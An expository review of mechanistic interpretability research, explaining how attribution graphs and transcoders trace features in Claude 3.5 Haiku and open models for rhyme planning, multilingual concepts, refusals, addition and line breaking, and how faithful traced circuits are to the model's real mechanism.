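Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and added those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, then had the model finish each line while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme equally often from both kinds of line, so the altered lines did not lead into it any better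 than the unaltered ones.

The larger models may plan for short phrases. In a few couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted similar features in neutral stories, only about 10% of the results, even in the 14B model, were coherent, contained the target word and led up to it with a suitable phrase.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) report more cases of backward planning. They studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3 models. To steer a model, they averaged its activations over lines with one rhyme and over lines with another, then added the difference between the two averages at a single token near the end of a couplet's first line, without using learned features. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy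 will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

The researchers then deleted the first line and the last word, and had each model finish the second line with no sign that it had to rhyme. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance. For steered lines, they produced the target rhyme about as often as they produced the original rhyme for unsteered lines. The upcoming rhyme had therefore influenced the words before it. Steering towards a noun also changed whether the models wrote "a" or "an" before it.

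The two studies may disagree because their tests differed. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small benefit that came from the preceding words. They also changed only the rhyme features that an automatic rule had found, and the rule missed some. Both studies found that planning gets stronger as models get larger. Forward planning therefore has good support outside Haiku, while the evidence for backward planning over a whole line depends on how researchers measure it.

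The location of the plan also varies between models. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, while steering at the last word of the first line worked in all models. In four couplets from Gemma 2 9B, copying over the steered outputs of two attention heads reproduced 59 to 93% of steering's effect.

### Features shared between languages

Many of Haiku's features respond to the same concept in several languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for "small" and for opposites lead to a group of "say large" features that is active in many languages. Other features track the language of the text, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text, and determine the language of the answer.

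Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The model therefore represents the question in much the same way in each language, but the most influential features differ.

The researchers changed each of the three parts separately:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
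- They replaced features for "small" with features for "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two replacements used features from English prompts, so their success in French and Chinese is good evidence that the features work across languages. But the synonym features determined the output only at about four times their normal activation, so the test is weaker evidence of their effect at normal strength.

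To see how general the sharing is, the researchers compared which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, with the largest difference for Chinese paired with English or French. This comparison involved no interventions, but it covered far more text than the three prompts.

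Researchers disagree about whether models "think in English". Lindsey and colleagues interpret their results as showing that Haiku shares concepts across languages but treats English as its default output, because its multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on English words. Sawant and Krejčí describe the same pattern, in which early and late layers are separate for each language and the middle layers are shared. In experiments they describe, changing late features switched the output language, whereas in Haiku changing early features did. Sawant and Krejčí attribute the shared middle to model architecture and not merely to the amount of English in the training data. Interventions on a trained model can't settle that, because they show which features the model uses but not why it learned them.

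### Declining to answer about unknown names

When the prompt is "Which sport does Michael Batkin play?", Haiku responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a definitive record of such a person. When the same question is about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball". In the Batkin graph, features for sports promote naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. Features for unfamiliar names activate this group, as do features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. In the Jordan graph, features for known names and known answers inhibit the group.

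Lindsey and colleagues interpret this to mean that Haiku declines by default and that recognising the name suppresses this default. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they inhibited the same features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical", which suggest uncertainty.

Other results fit this explanation less well. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline, and most interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

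This account may also explain some false answers. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a well-known paper that he did not write. Several "known answer" and "known name" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The model may have recognised Karpathy's name, which may have switched off the "can't answer" features even though the model lacked information about his papers.

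The need for strong interventions is a serious concern, because a feature may control a behaviour when researchers push it far beyond its usual range and still do little in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B with SAE features for known and unknown names that Ferrando and others had published in 2025. They paired a question about an unknown name with a similar one about a known name. They then copied the feature's activation from the first question into the second and measured

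$$\rho = \frac{\text{change in how often the model declines}}{\text{natural difference between the two kinds of question}} .$$

Suppose a model declines 80% of questions about unknown names and 20% of questions about known ones. If copying the feature's activation raises the rate for known names from 20% to 26%, then $\rho = 6/60 = 0.1$, and the feature by itself accounts for a tenth of the difference.

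Che and Li confirmed that strong steering with the "unknown name" feature makes the model decline. But activations within the feature's natural range barely changed the behaviour, and copying either feature transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. The test can detect such effects, because a direction for refusing instructions had an effect at natural values. Successful steering is therefore not enough to establish that a model normally relies on a feature. This result doesn't refute the Haiku account, which concerns another model and groups of features instead of single ones.

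Other models may not decline by default either. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) traced attention heads and MLPs, rather than features, in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They subtracted the highest logit among tokens that begin a phrase like "I don't know" from the highest logit among all other tokens, so a positive difference means the model leans towards answering. The difference was zero or more for 27% of questions that had no answer.

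In these models, the components that promote an answer act in earlier layers, and those that promote declining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision. In Haiku's graphs, the model instead has to overcome a tendency to decline before it answers. The questions also differ. Nguyen and colleagues used questions with no definite answer or with missing information, while the Haiku cases are about unfamiliar people.

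### From specific harms to a general refusal

Haiku also refuses harmful requests that it could answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Haiku refuses because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it will advertise either product alone. It usually begins refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers traced back from the word "I". They tested the resulting graph by removing important groups of features and recording how the model's response changed.

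They then estimated how strongly features feed each other across many texts, not just this prompt. They started from a feature that is active on many kinds of harmful request. Many of the features that feed it represent particular harms, such as backdoors in computer systems, and are active mostly in ordinary documents. The harmful-request feature in turn feeds refusal features in later layers. The researchers also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential when the model refused. The output directions of these features form several loose groups, so refusal seems to involve more than a single yes-or-no signal.

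The researchers suggest that Haiku learned about separate harms during pretraining, and that later training as an assistant connected them to a general "harmful request" feature. Their evidence is that CLTs trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. But this could also be because a CLT mostly learns features that are active in its training text, and ordinary documents contain few refusals. Comparing the model before and after its training as an assistant would test the hypothesis more directly.

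### Tracing from an image

Tracing can also start from a picture. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes per-layer transcoders trained on text and images for Gemma 3 4B. The model converts an image into 256 vectors and processes them together with the text tokens. Features that respond to these vectors are hard to label because the vectors don't correspond to words. To label them, the researchers used maps of where the image encoder attended and collected 20 to 100 images related to each image they traced.

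In their clearest test, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". They suppressed the middle-layer features for the appearance of Mars and activated the corresponding Earth features, which they had found by tracing a picture of Earth. Features in later layers and the model's answer then changed to Earth. The test resembles the exchange of Texas for California, but the evidence is weaker because they ran it on a model whose MLPs they had replaced with transcoders, and they judged the results by inspection, without a numerical score.

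They also traced a common mistake, in which the model outputs "five" as the number of fingers on a six-fingered hand. Features for a typical hand strongly activated features for "five", while visual features for "6" were about as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The researchers suggest that the image encoder emphasises the general idea of a hand and the language part of the model amplifies it. The model does have features for counting objects, but the hand features can outweigh them.

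When the picture showed the sum 1 + 2, features for the appearance of a "3" became active in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a calculation done partly with visual features. They acknowledge that in such tasks it is hard to tell features that carry out the calculation from features that represent its result.

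## How does a model add two numbers, and what does the trace miss?

For most topics, researchers have to infer what a feature does from samples of text. Addition is easier to study because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and researchers can record a feature's activation on every one. Ameisen and colleagues did this with prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". Claude 3.5 Haiku answers all of them correctly, and the 18-layer research model answers 98.6%.

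An operand plot displays a feature's activation at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid, with the first number along one axis and the second along the other. The pattern shows what the feature responds to.

| Feature is active when | Pattern in the operand plot |
|---|---|
| one of the numbers ends in 9 | parallel lines, ten apart |
| one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | a regular grid of dots |
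| the sum ends in 5 | diagonal stripes, ten apart |
| the sum is near 92 | one broad diagonal band |

### The paths for 36+59

In Haiku's graph for 36+59, one path computes the last digit of the answer while others estimate its size. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a feature for that pair of endings, which feeds a "sum ends in 5" feature. On a rough size path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a "sum is near 92" feature. Another path estimates the size more precisely. The paths join at features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. Because 95 is the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5, a rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough to determine the sum.

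Haiku's own explanation differs from the method in the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, Haiku said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the shorter prompt.

### Why there are lookup-table features

Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", lookup-table features, because each works like one entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs them as an intermediate stage, since a "sum ends in 5" feature can't be computed from the two numbers in one step.

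A feature takes a weighted sum of its inputs and is active if the result exceeds a threshold. As long as the information about the two numbers $x$ and $y$ is still separate, the feature's input has the form

$$h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c,$$

where $u$ is the contribution of the first number, $v$ that of the second, and $c$ a constant. If we take two sums, $x+y$ and $z+w$, and swap their second numbers, the total input stays the same:

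$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y).$$

If both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too. So a feature that is active on $x+y$ and $z+w$ is also active on $x+w$ or $z+y$, which is called the parallelogram constraint.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a "sum = 5" feature. It should be active on 1+4 and 2+3, but any weights that achieve this also make it wrongly active on 1+3 or 2+4, which add up to 4 and 6.

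A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. Let $u$ be 1 for numbers ending in 6, let $v$ be 1 for numbers ending in 9, let both be 0 otherwise, and set the threshold at 1.5. The feature is active on 36+59 and 16+29. Swapping the second numbers gives 36+29 and 16+59, which also end in 6 and 9, so the feature should be active on them too. In the next step, a "sum ends in 5" feature can add up the outputs of the lookup-table features for 6 and 9, for 7 and 8, and so on. Ameisen and colleagues found these connections in the virtual weights between features.

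Rough estimates need an intermediate step for the same reason. If a feature for sums near 92 is computed in a single step and is active on both 40+52 and 60+32, it must also be active on 40+32 or 60+52, even though those sums are 72 and 112. A single step can produce a feature for sums above some value, since its input can grow with both numbers.

### Testing the paths

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the last-digit features for either number weakened the rest of the last-digit path but had little effect on the estimates of size. When they suppressed the rough-size features, the rough path weakened and the last-digit path was unaffected. These results are good evidence that the paths are largely separate.

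The answers themselves are harder to explain. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91. Both answers are in the nineties, so the model kept its estimate of the sum's size each time. Using the remaining digit twice would explain the 8 in 98, because 9+9 is 18, but not the 1 in 91, because 6+6 is 12. The researchers advise against reading much into the 98.

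Suppressing the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of five numbers. This fits the graph, since an estimate of the sum's size without its last digit leaves several nearby answers plausible.

Lindsey and colleagues got a cleaner result from text with no addition problem in it. The same lookup-table feature is active in citations of the journal *Polymer* when the model predicts the year for volume 36. The journal's first volume dates from 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9. The feature is also active in tables of astronomical measurements when the model predicts the minute at which an observation ends. The researchers did not work out how the model recognises that these texts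 require addition.

The result of a sum can also be an intermediate step. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which Haiku completes with 27, the "4 + 5" features promote the answer 9. But they also feed features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and features for the type of expression help determine which effect is stronger.

### Addition by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a different method. They studied three open models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) on the same 10,000 sums, but started from the way the models represent numbers instead of from learned features. In GPT-J, one direction in the residual stream grows roughly in line with the number, and other parts of the stream repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They combined these patterns, and a slower one with a period of 100, into a single formula:

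$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\,\Big]^\top .$$

The matrix $C$ maps these nine values into the residual stream. With a single period, the points would form an ordinary helix, which circles as it rises. There are four periods here, so each number has a position on four circles at once.

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 0.6 of a turn and 59 is at 0.9. Their sum is 1.5 turns, which ends at the same point as half a turn, the position for numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, the position for 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10, so a small error would change the answer. The period-100 circle can therefore supply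 the approximate size of the sum and the period-10 circle its last digit, much as the separate paths do in Haiku's graph.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and then replaced that number's activations. Substituting the real activations for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34. Activations from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the same number of principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most). A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the formula captures most of the information the model uses about the first number. The formula was less successful on other tasks, and principal components did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

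According to their account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs read the answer from it. The evidence is weakest for the construction of the new helix. Rotating one point by the angle of another means computing values such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta ,$$

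and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where or how GPT-J multiplies these numbers. They established that the helix for the sum appears, but not that the model produces it by rotation.

Circles of this kind also appear in problems that aren't written as sums. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study of a Llama model, trained probes on ordinary addition to find the circles that represent the answer. The same probes found similar circles when the model worked with hours, months and weekdays.

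### How features break up a curve

Lindsey, Nanda and colleagues use addition as their main example of how transcoders can "shatter" the geometry of a model's representations. If numbers lie on a helix, a single rule (rotate by the second number) covers every sum. The attribution graphs instead show separate lookup-table features, which have a hundred pairs of last digits to cover. Transcoder training rewards features for preserving the information in the MLP's output, but not for keeping the relations between inputs easy to see.

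The sparsity penalty contributes to the problem. Suppose a model stores a value as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has one feature along each axis. Reconstructing a point halfway between the axes takes an activation of 0.71 from each feature, or 1.41 in total. A new feature pointing at that point would need an activation of only 1. A penalty on total activation therefore favours adding features that each cover a smaller part of the circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) warns that SAEs may use so many features to cover such curves that they fail to learn rarer features.

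The clearest example of this drawback comes from a different task. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters are already on the line, how long lines usually are and how long the next word is. None of these numbers appear in the text.

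The researchers found ten features for the number of characters so far. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and two or three are usually active together. They also averaged the residual stream separately for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisted curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. The ten features mark points along this curve, and combining neighbouring features approximates the points in between. Changing the model's position on the curve changed whether it inserted a line break.

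Certain attention heads detect that the end of the line is near, and the curve makes this step much simpler to describe. Describing it with features requires a list of matches, such as a "35 to 50 characters so far" feature at the current token with a "previous line had 40 to 60 characters" feature at the previous line break. In the geometric description, a head's QK part rotates the curve for the current count until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when only a few characters remain, whatever the line width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of working with the list a "complexity tax", but they consider both descriptions true.

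But they found the curve with the help of the features. They first tried to work out the mechanism with probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model represents the current count and the line width separately. A linear probe predicted the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), which could easily have led them to think the counts lie on a straight line. They learned from the features which quantities to look for, then constructed the curve by hand. Doing this by hand is practical for a known quantity such as a character count, but much harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

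The study also found little sign that larger dictionaries keep subdividing the curve. Dictionaries of different sizes divided it into very similar ranges, although some features also depended on the line width. In open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* also found SAE features that are each most active around a particular position in the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained only to break lines, the curve appeared at about the same time as accurate predictions. Removing the curve had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as it formed.

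Researchers can recover some of the lost geometry automatically. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) groups SAE features by their activations, and the groups included known curves for temperature and colour. The shape is clearest when researchers project the activations onto the space that a group's directions span. The paper calls this a workaround, because the features are still individual directions and someone has to reassemble the curve afterwards.

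### One mechanism or two?

The two accounts of addition are compatible, because a lookup-table feature can read its inputs from circles. For numbers $a$ and $b$, consider a feature with the input

$$\cos\tfrac{2\pi (a-6)}{10} + \cos\tfrac{2\pi (b-9)}{10} .$$

The input is 2 when $a$ ends in 6 and $b$ ends in 9, and at most 1.81 otherwise, so a threshold of 1.9 would work, though with little room for error. Adding the same terms for periods 5 and 2 raises the input to 6 for the right pair and to at most 3.5 for any other. If each lookup-table feature then writes the point for the last digit of its pair's sum, such as 5 for the pair 6 and 9, the features together produce the circle for the sum. This is a way to get from two helices to a third, the step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain, without multiplying any cosines.

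The best evidence on whether a real model works this way comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which Kantamneni and Tegmark also studied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found neurons in the instruction-tuned version for the same kinds of properties as Haiku's features, including the last digit and the tens digit of the sum. Shabalin and Piotrowski discuss a group of 28 neurons in layer 18 of the base model that fall into sets with periods from 2 to 100. Setting these neurons to zero lowers accuracy on addition from about 94% to 23.6%. Removing 87 addition features from a transcoder for the same layer lowers it to 30.6%. Most of the relevant features closely match individual neurons, so the periodic description and the feature description of this layer largely concern the same units.

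The match is incomplete. Ameisen and colleagues found that some of their features resemble the periodic neurons in GPT-J, but others respond to numbers that start with 9 or 95, a pattern that does not fit a short list of periods. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that a model may use rotation alongside other methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly suggests that a model may use both rules of thumb and exact computation to compare quantities.

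Finding circles in a model also doesn't establish how it adds. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch. When answers spanned several tokens, the task forced the models to solve smaller problems that produce circles. When each answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and whether circles appeared depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Haiku may therefore add differently from GPT-J. A direct test would be to rotate one number's position on the circles in a model with trained transcoders and check whether the lookup-table features for the new digit become active.

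## Does the traced circuit match the model's own mechanism?

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly and still compute it differently. Suppose an MLP returns the absolute value of its input, but every input in the transcoder's training data is positive. A transcoder with a single feature that copies positive inputs would have no training error, but given an input of −2, it would return 0 instead of 2.

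Mechanistic faithfulness is how closely the steps a replacement model takes to reach its outputs match those of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder could have zero error on its training text and still have learned a fundamentally different function.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that when researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders, they underestimated the risk that a traced circuit differs from the model's own mechanism. An SAE describes only what a model's activations contain. If its features make sense and rebuild the activations, the description is valid, even if it is awkward for studying computation. A transcoder also describes how one activation produces another, and that description can be false. However, the transcoders have to match the real residual stream after every layer, which limits how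 far their mechanism can differ from the model's. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory must agree after every step are probably the same program.

Comparing a replacement model's outputs with the original's can't settle whether the two share a mechanism because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, matching outputs reveals only differences that show up in behaviour. Intervening on the original model is a more independent check. When researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the original model, Haiku, answered "Sacramento". A replacement model that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear.

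### Changing a feature in the real model

Ameisen and colleagues call their intervention method constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and start from the MLP outputs of the original run. In each layer of the range, they replace the feature's original contribution to the MLP output with its contribution at a new activation. They hold the resulting outputs fixed and let the model compute the later layers normally, except that the attention weights keep their values from the original run.

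Holding the MLP outputs fixed prevents double counting. Suppose a CLT feature adds 2 to the MLP outputs in layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the layer-3 MLP may produce its 2 only because it receives the 2 from layer 2 as input. If a researcher tried to remove the feature by subtracting 2 from each output as the model runs, the first subtraction would already bring the layer-3 output down to 0, and the second would push it to −2. Constrained patching avoids this by setting both outputs to 0.

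The range can't cover every layer, because fixing every MLP output would leave nothing to test. Where the range ends also affects the result. In the acronym example, a range that covers layer 13 and later would block most of the effect the researchers want to measure, that of "Analytics" on "DAG".

Direct effects are almost certain to match the graph because, with attention frozen, they depend only on fixed weights. Indirect effects are therefore a better test. If a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word, then suppressing A should weaken C and make the word less likely.

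### How well the graphs predict interventions

On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted the change better than the feature's activation did.

They then compared each feature's influence on later features with the effect of removing it, using a patching range of three layers. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two measures ranked all feature pairs in the same order. Few pairs had a large influence and no effect, or the reverse. But the comparison ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and it includes direct effects, on which the two measures are nearly certain to agree.

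A more general test was to make the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, and compare how later activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent if the shifts have the same length, because the squared length of their difference is then $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times that of either shift. After one layer, the replacement model therefore gets the direction of an effect roughly right, but with considerable error.

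The match gets much worse over several layers. The predicted direction of the effect drifts gradually, while its predicted size can be far off, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect the frozen rescaling of the stream causes this, since the original model adjusts its rescaling after a change and the replacement does not. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well. Their error was smaller after one layer but built up slightly faster in the largest versions.

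The successful interventions in the case studies were easier tests to pass, which may explain why they seem hard to reconcile with these results. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other features and outputs moved in the expected direction. They typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They also adjusted the strength of the intervention. In the acronym example, the group that promotes an A as the second letter contains a single feature. Reversing that feature's activation hardly changed the output, but setting it to −5 times its original value did change it.

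Choosing the most effective layer and strength makes it easier to confirm that a group matters somewhere, but it doesn't test the numbers on the edges. In principle, a graph predicts how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other feature. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate only at a very coarse level.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original doesn't have. The original is a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input:

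$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Each coordinate of a training input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the two features per coordinate that the formula describes.

Olah then made one input appear again and again, the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. With $p$ as 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$:

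$$p\;\text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b),$$

where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The original layer does nothing special at $p$. The transcoder memorised it because the correct solution needs three active features there and the memorised one needs only one. Memorisation depended on the product of two quantities, how often the point was repeated and how strongly training rewarded sparsity.

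The ordinary features for the first three coordinates remained but had rotated so that they were inactive at $p$. An example with invented weights shows what can go wrong as a result. Let the three features read $x_1 - x_2 - x_3$, $x_2 - x_1 - x_3$ and $x_3 - x_1 - x_2$, and let the memorised feature have $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$.

| First three coordinates | Correct output | Transcoder's output | Active features |
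|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | the first ordinary feature |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | the memorised feature |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | none |

If inputs like the last one are rare in training, the error adds little to the training loss. A researcher who traced the repeated point would get a false explanation of the model's mechanism even though the reconstruction was perfect.

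Language models memorise some texts, and a faithful transcoder should have features for those texts. Finding such a feature in a trace therefore doesn't show whether the model or the transcoder memorised the text.

### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the real layer does. At $p$, each of the first three outputs of the original layer depends only on its own input. In the transcoder with the invented weights, the memorised feature makes every one of them depend on all three inputs. For these coordinates, the two Jacobians are

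$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The outputs at $p$ are identical, but six of the nine slopes are wrong. Jacobian matching adds the sum of the squared differences to the training loss, which here is 6. Computing full Jacobians for a real model would be extremely expensive, so Olah estimates the sum by comparing how the two layers respond to a change in a random direction $v$:

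$$\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2 .$$

In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though the ordinary features for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

Larger models may be harder to fix in this way. A transcoder could learn features with large weights that are barely active, which would correct the slopes with little loss of sparsity but wouldn't make the mechanism right. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons, changes along that concept's direction produce one large response, but the neurons also respond weakly to nine other directions because they help represent other things. A transcoder that matched the model perfectly would copy these weak responses, which are side effects of superposition. Olah presents the whole proposal as preliminary and expresses low confidence in it.

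In trained language models too, a transcoder can reconstruct a layer's output accurately without matching the layer's own units. In the small model from *Sparse Transformer*, whose true MLP units are known, a transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between each true output vector and the closest learned one was 0.71, or an angle of about 45 degrees. The transcoder had exactly as many features as the layer had neurons, so it could have represented every neuron. Part of the mismatch may come from neurons that rarely activate, which count as much as the others in this average but have little effect on the error.

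Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians for six transcoders trained on Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, cosine similarity to the real MLP's Jacobian was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the transcoders than for a sparse set of the model's own neurons. Features that closely resemble single neurons accounted for almost all of the transcoders' similarity. The other features contributed only about 0.1 in most layers, although finding units beyond single neurons was a main reason for training transcoders.

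### A circuit with a missing step

CLTs have a further way to go wrong, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later MLP. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, demonstrates this on a small model that computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d).$$

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The researchers set the model's weights by hand, so they knew its mechanism. With 1 for true and −1 for false, the first MLP computes

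$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second computes

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a$ and $d$ are true and $b$ and $c$ are false, then $e$ and $h$ are 1 and the answer $i$ is 1. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, both $e$ and $f$ are 0, so the sum is at most 1 and $i$ is 0.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both MLPs perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Eight first-layer features produced all of this output, acting as a lookup table. Four activate on the four input combinations that make the formula true, and write both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activate when one of the XORs is false, and cancel the corresponding values.

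A trace made with this CLT would show the inputs feeding the answer directly. In the real model, the answer depends on the intermediate values, and stopping the second MLP from reading them breaks the computation. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same data captured this dependence, with second-layer features that read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

The sparsity penalty favors the shortcut because letting an active first-layer feature also write to the second layer adds less penalty than activating a separate second-layer feature. Suppose every decoder vector has length 1 and every activation is 1. One feature that writes to both layers has a joined decoder of length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while the decoders of two separate features have a total length of 2. The tanh function widens this gap, as it did for the Copenhagen features that the CLT merged into layer 1. That merge removed repetition,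 but the shortcut removes a step of the calculation.

A lookup table gets impractical as problems grow. An AND of ten XORs takes 21 neurons in two steps, but a table would need an entry for each of the 1,024 input combinations that make it true. This growth only partly limits the shortcut, because the penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not how many exist, and a CLT with millions of features has room for many tables.

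Readers questioned how much the missing step matters. One argued that a wrong circuit is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the CLT and the original model give different answers. The researchers agreed that this test would be useful but consider faithfulness a stronger requirement. For example, a model that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses the method taught in school would give the same answer on every input, but an explanation of how one works would be false for the other.

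Another reader suggested that a single layer could compute this function for every input, and asked whether skipping a step would then matter. The researchers replied that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, which it did in two steps. The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation is for. The one-step account may be enough to predict the answer, but it wrongly predicts what happens when someone changes the intermediate values.

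### Signs of skipped steps in language models

No one knows the true circuits of a large language model, so the evidence on whether traced circuits match them is indirect. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the number was similar across layers in the per-layer transcoders.

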